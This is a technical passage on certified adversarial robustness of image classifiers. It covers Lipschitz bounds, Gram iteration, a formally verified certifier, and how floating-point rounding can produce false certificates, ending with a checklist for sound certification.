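Lai and colleagues measured the certified accuracy of a BRONet with 37 million parameters and its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. These are, respectively, lower and upper limits on the network's true robust accuracy. The table gives both limits in per cent, at the same Euclidean radii and for the same network design.

| Dataset | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
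|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.9–76.1 | 55.3–69.7 | 40.4–62.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.0–47.3 | 28.7–41.0 | 19.4–35.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 29.2–36.3 | 19.7–31.7 | 12.3–27.5 |

At 36/255, certified accuracy is 6 to 7 percentage points below accuracy under attack, so the certificates miss few robust images. At 108/255 on CIFAR-10, the gap is 22 points. Loose certificates and adversarial examples that the attack missed could both contribute, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

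### Randomized smoothing

In September 2023, randomized smoothing had the best results on a public leaderboard of certified defences, and Hu, Leino and colleagues described a noticeable gap between it and Lipschitz-based methods. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) calls both approaches the state of the art for Euclidean perturbations.

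The LipNeXt results do not show how large the gap with smoothing is now. Hu and colleagues chose radius 1 on ImageNet because smoothing research commonly uses it, but they list no smoothing scores beside their own. A fair comparison would also need the same training data and test images. Smoothing can take tens of thousands of runs per image, so researchers usually test it on 1% of ImageNet's validation images, as Hu, Zou and colleagues note. With only 500 images, chance alone can move a score by about two points. Smoothing studies also typically accept a 0.1% risk of a false certificate.

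### Small images and one kind of distance

Most of the evidence comes from small images. Even those in Tiny-ImageNet are only 64 by 64 pixels. Hu, Zou and colleagues reported the first fast deterministic certificates for ImageNet only in 2023, with 35.0% certified accuracy at 36/255. The later ImageNet scores here come from only a few designs.

Nearly all the scores also measure robustness in Euclidean distance, which carries over only partly to the maximum norm. Lai and colleagues attacked a BRONet on CIFAR-10 with maximum-norm perturbations. At a size of 2/255 it kept 68.8% accuracy, compared with 65.8% and 65.9% for two networks trained for that norm, which had certificates for about 63% of the images. At 8/255 it kept only 21.0% against known attacks, while networks trained for that norm and size were certified to keep about 35% against any attack of that size. Altstidl and colleagues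 raised the certified figure at 8/255 to 41.78% by adding generated images to the training data.

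## Is the certificate valid when a computer calculates it?

The certificate is a theorem about real numbers, but a computer rounds them. The common float32 format keeps about seven significant digits, so almost every addition and multiplication introduces a small error. Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding can affect both the certifier (the program that calculates the Lipschitz bound and checks the margin) and the network that produces the scores.

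Rounding in the certifier can make a certificate false. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein found adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear classifiers and verified neural networks, because rounding had made the radii slightly too large. They recommend rounded interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up.

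### Estimates from below

Stopping power iteration too early can cause a much larger error than rounding. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so an unfinished estimate makes the Lipschitz bound too small and the certified radius too large.

These errors multiply across layers. Suppose each of ten layers has a norm of 1.00, but the program estimates it as 0.95. The product of the estimates is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so the program computes a radius 1.67 times the valid one. It would certify an image with a margin of 0.12 at a radius of 36/255, although the valid radius is only about 22/255. An error of 5% per layer is realistic, since the norms that Newhouse and colleagues measured after two rounds of power iteration were about 10% above their limit.

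The larger radius may be safe if the product bound is loose enough to compensate, but there is no proof that it is. More rounds reduce the error but do not make the estimate an upper bound.

### Gram iteration

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, approach the spectral norm from above instead. Their method starts with A₀ = W and repeats

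Aₖ = Aₖ₋₁ᵀ Aₖ₋₁.

After n steps, the bound is

‖W‖₂ ≤ ‖Aₙ‖_F^(1/2ⁿ),

where the Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. This also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it can't be smaller than the largest one. Each step squares every singular value, which makes the largest dominate the sum, and the root at the end undoes the squaring.

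The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has spectral norm 1.6180 and Frobenius norm √3 ≈ 1.732. One step gives the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), whose Frobenius norm is √7, and the square root of √7 is 1.627. A second step gives the matrix with rows (2, 3) and (3, 5), whose Frobenius norm is √47, and the fourth root of √47 is 1.6181. All three results are valid upper bounds on the spectral norm, so stopping early makes certificates smaller but still valid.

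In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration converged to numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Gram iteration is slowest on orthogonal matrices, because no singular value dominates. For an orthogonal matrix of size 512 by 512, its bound starts at 22.6 and falls to 1.10 after five steps and 1.0008 after twelve.

Repeated squaring can produce numbers too large for the computer to represent. In the example, the norm of A₁₂ is about 10⁸⁵⁶, while even the more precise float64 format only goes up to about 10³⁰⁸. Programs therefore divide the matrix by its Frobenius norm at each step. They must undo all these divisions at the end, or the result would no longer be an upper bound. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) extends the proof to other matrix norms. For convolutions that wrap around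 at the edges, the program runs the iteration on the matrix of each spatial frequency and takes the largest result.

### A formally verified certifier

Even with the right formula, the code may contain mistakes. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool that checks proofs about the code. They also found three errors in the GloRo implementation that Leino and colleagues had published:

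- For layers with small weights, the program could underestimate the norm. It added a small constant during power iteration to avoid dividing by zero, and this constant could outweigh the real values.
- If all the scores were equal, the program certified the prediction at any radius. Such an input lies on a decision boundary, so its certified radius should be zero.
- For extremely small weights, rounding could reduce the Lipschitz bound to zero, and the program then certified every prediction at any radius.

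To demonstrate the first error, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier with 98.45% clean accuracy. They then rescaled the weights of two layers while leaving the network's function and true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. The GloRo program reported 98.42% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.58, far above the 62.8% that Leino and colleagues had reached with a network trained for robustness. But Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images. Someone could therefore publish a fragile model that the GloRo program would rate as highly robust.

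The errors made little difference for networks trained normally with GloRo. The verified program's certified accuracy was 0.01 percentage points lower than the original program's on MNIST and 0.22 points lower on CIFAR-10.

The Dafny proof guarantees that if the program certifies a prediction at radius ε, no input within ε gets a different class. The program calculates with exact fractions, so ordinary rounding errors do not arise. To keep the fractions manageable, it cuts numbers to 16 decimal places during Gram iteration, then bounds the resulting error and adds that bound to the norm. Calculating the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. After that, each certificate took about 8 milliseconds.

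The guarantee from Tobler and colleagues takes some standard facts of linear algebra as given, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It also assumes that the network calculates its scores in exact arithmetic, although real networks round their results. Their program covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, which excludes the convolutional and MaxMin networks with the best certified accuracy.

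### Rounding in the forward pass

Rounding errors in the network can make a certificate false even when the Lipschitz bound is loose. Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers from the Dafny work, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, a search found no false certificate for any test image.

Murray then deliberately increased the rounding errors by adding one million to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer and choosing output biases to cancel it. In exact arithmetic, this barely changes the scores, and biases don't affect the Lipschitz bound. But float32 numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so adding a million and subtracting it later rounds away small differences. The altered MNIST network still had 98.33% clean accuracy, and the verified program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24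 of them, the search found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

Using a larger Lipschitz bound cannot solve this problem. Rounding to whole numbers, for example, turns 0.499 into 0 and 0.501 into 1, and the jump stays just as large however close the two inputs are. A network that rounds therefore has no Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the bound for the exact network and requires, for every rival class,

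computed score gap > L · ε + E₀ + E_ε,

where L bounds how fast the exact gap can change. E₀ bounds the rounding error in the gap at the original input, and E_ε bounds it at every input within ε. The program calculates both errors layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by about its spectral norm and adds a new error, which grows with the size of the layer's inputs and the number of products it adds up. The program also checks that no value can become too large for the number format.

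The table shows certified accuracy in per cent for float32 networks. The last column uses measurements from an additional float64 run to tighten the error bounds. EMNIST is a benchmark of handwritten characters, here with 62 classes.

| Dataset and radius | Ignoring network rounding | Worst-case error bounds | Bounds with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
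| EMNIST, 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

Murray attributes the large loss of certificates on CIFAR-10 to the length of the input vectors, which is about 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Longer inputs produce larger rounding errors, and a small radius leaves less margin to cover them. Network size doesn't explain the loss, because the EMNIST and CIFAR-10 networks have the same hidden layers. Accounting for rounding removed no certificates with float64 but removed all of them with float16, which keeps only about three digits.

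Murray also ran Gram iteration in float64 and added a proven bound on its rounding error. This cut the time to compute the CIFAR-10 norms from 19 hours to 19.5 seconds, although the faster run used a newer laptop. A proof assistant checked the underlying theory, but not the Python program that implements it.

### Low-precision training

Hu and colleagues accept numerical errors when training LipNeXt in exchange for speed. They shorten the exponential series in the weight update and train in bfloat16, a format with only two to three significant digits. LipNeXt trained stably in this format, but LiResNet occasionally produced numbers too large to represent when trained on ImageNet, so they trained it in float32.

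Errors during training do not invalidate a certificate if someone measures the norms of the finished weight matrices, because the theorem depends only on those matrices. If 64 layers in sequence each have a measured norm bound of 1.0001, the product is 1.0064, and using it in place of 1 shrinks every certified radius by about 0.6%. The optimizer's periodic correction makes the matrices nearly orthogonal again but doesn't measure the remaining error. Hu and colleagues do not describe a final norm check or an analysis of rounding in the forward pass.

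The check has to use the weights as the deployed network stores them. The matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) is orthogonal, but bfloat16 stores 0.6 as about 0.6016 and 0.8 as about 0.8008, which raises the norm to about 1.0016. If 64 matrices in sequence had the same error, the product bound would be about 1.1, and certified radii computed with a bound of 1 would be about 10% too large.

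Rounding errors occur in the deployed forward pass with every prediction, so measuring the weights does not remove them. Murray's program rejects any layer where the number of inputs multiplied by the largest relative rounding error is 1 or more. In bfloat16, that error is 1/256, so the program would reject any layer with 256 or more inputs, and the main LipNeXt networks have at least 1,024 channels. The actual errors may be much smaller, since many accelerators multiply in low precision but add the results in float32. Murray leaves the analysis of such hardware to future work. The theory also requires activations that act on each neuron separately, so it doesn't yet cover MaxMin.

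### Checks for a sound certificate

To make sure that a deployed network's certificates are valid, its developers would need to:

1. Measure the final weights in the number format that the deployed network uses.
2. Bound every layer's norm from above and include the rounding error of that calculation. For a convolution, this means the norm of the whole map from image to image, with the padding that the network actually uses.
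3. Bound every other component, such as normalization, pooling and residual connections.
4. Round Lipschitz bounds up and certified radii down, and refuse to certify ties, overflows and invalid numbers.
5. Subtract a bound on the forward pass's rounding errors from the margin, covering both the original input and every input within the radius.
6. Confirm that the deployed software and hardware follow the arithmetic assumed in the analysis. Murray found, for example, that TensorFlow replaces extremely small float32 numbers with zero, which requires slightly larger error bounds.
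7. Attack the certified images, because a successful attack within the certified radius reveals an error.
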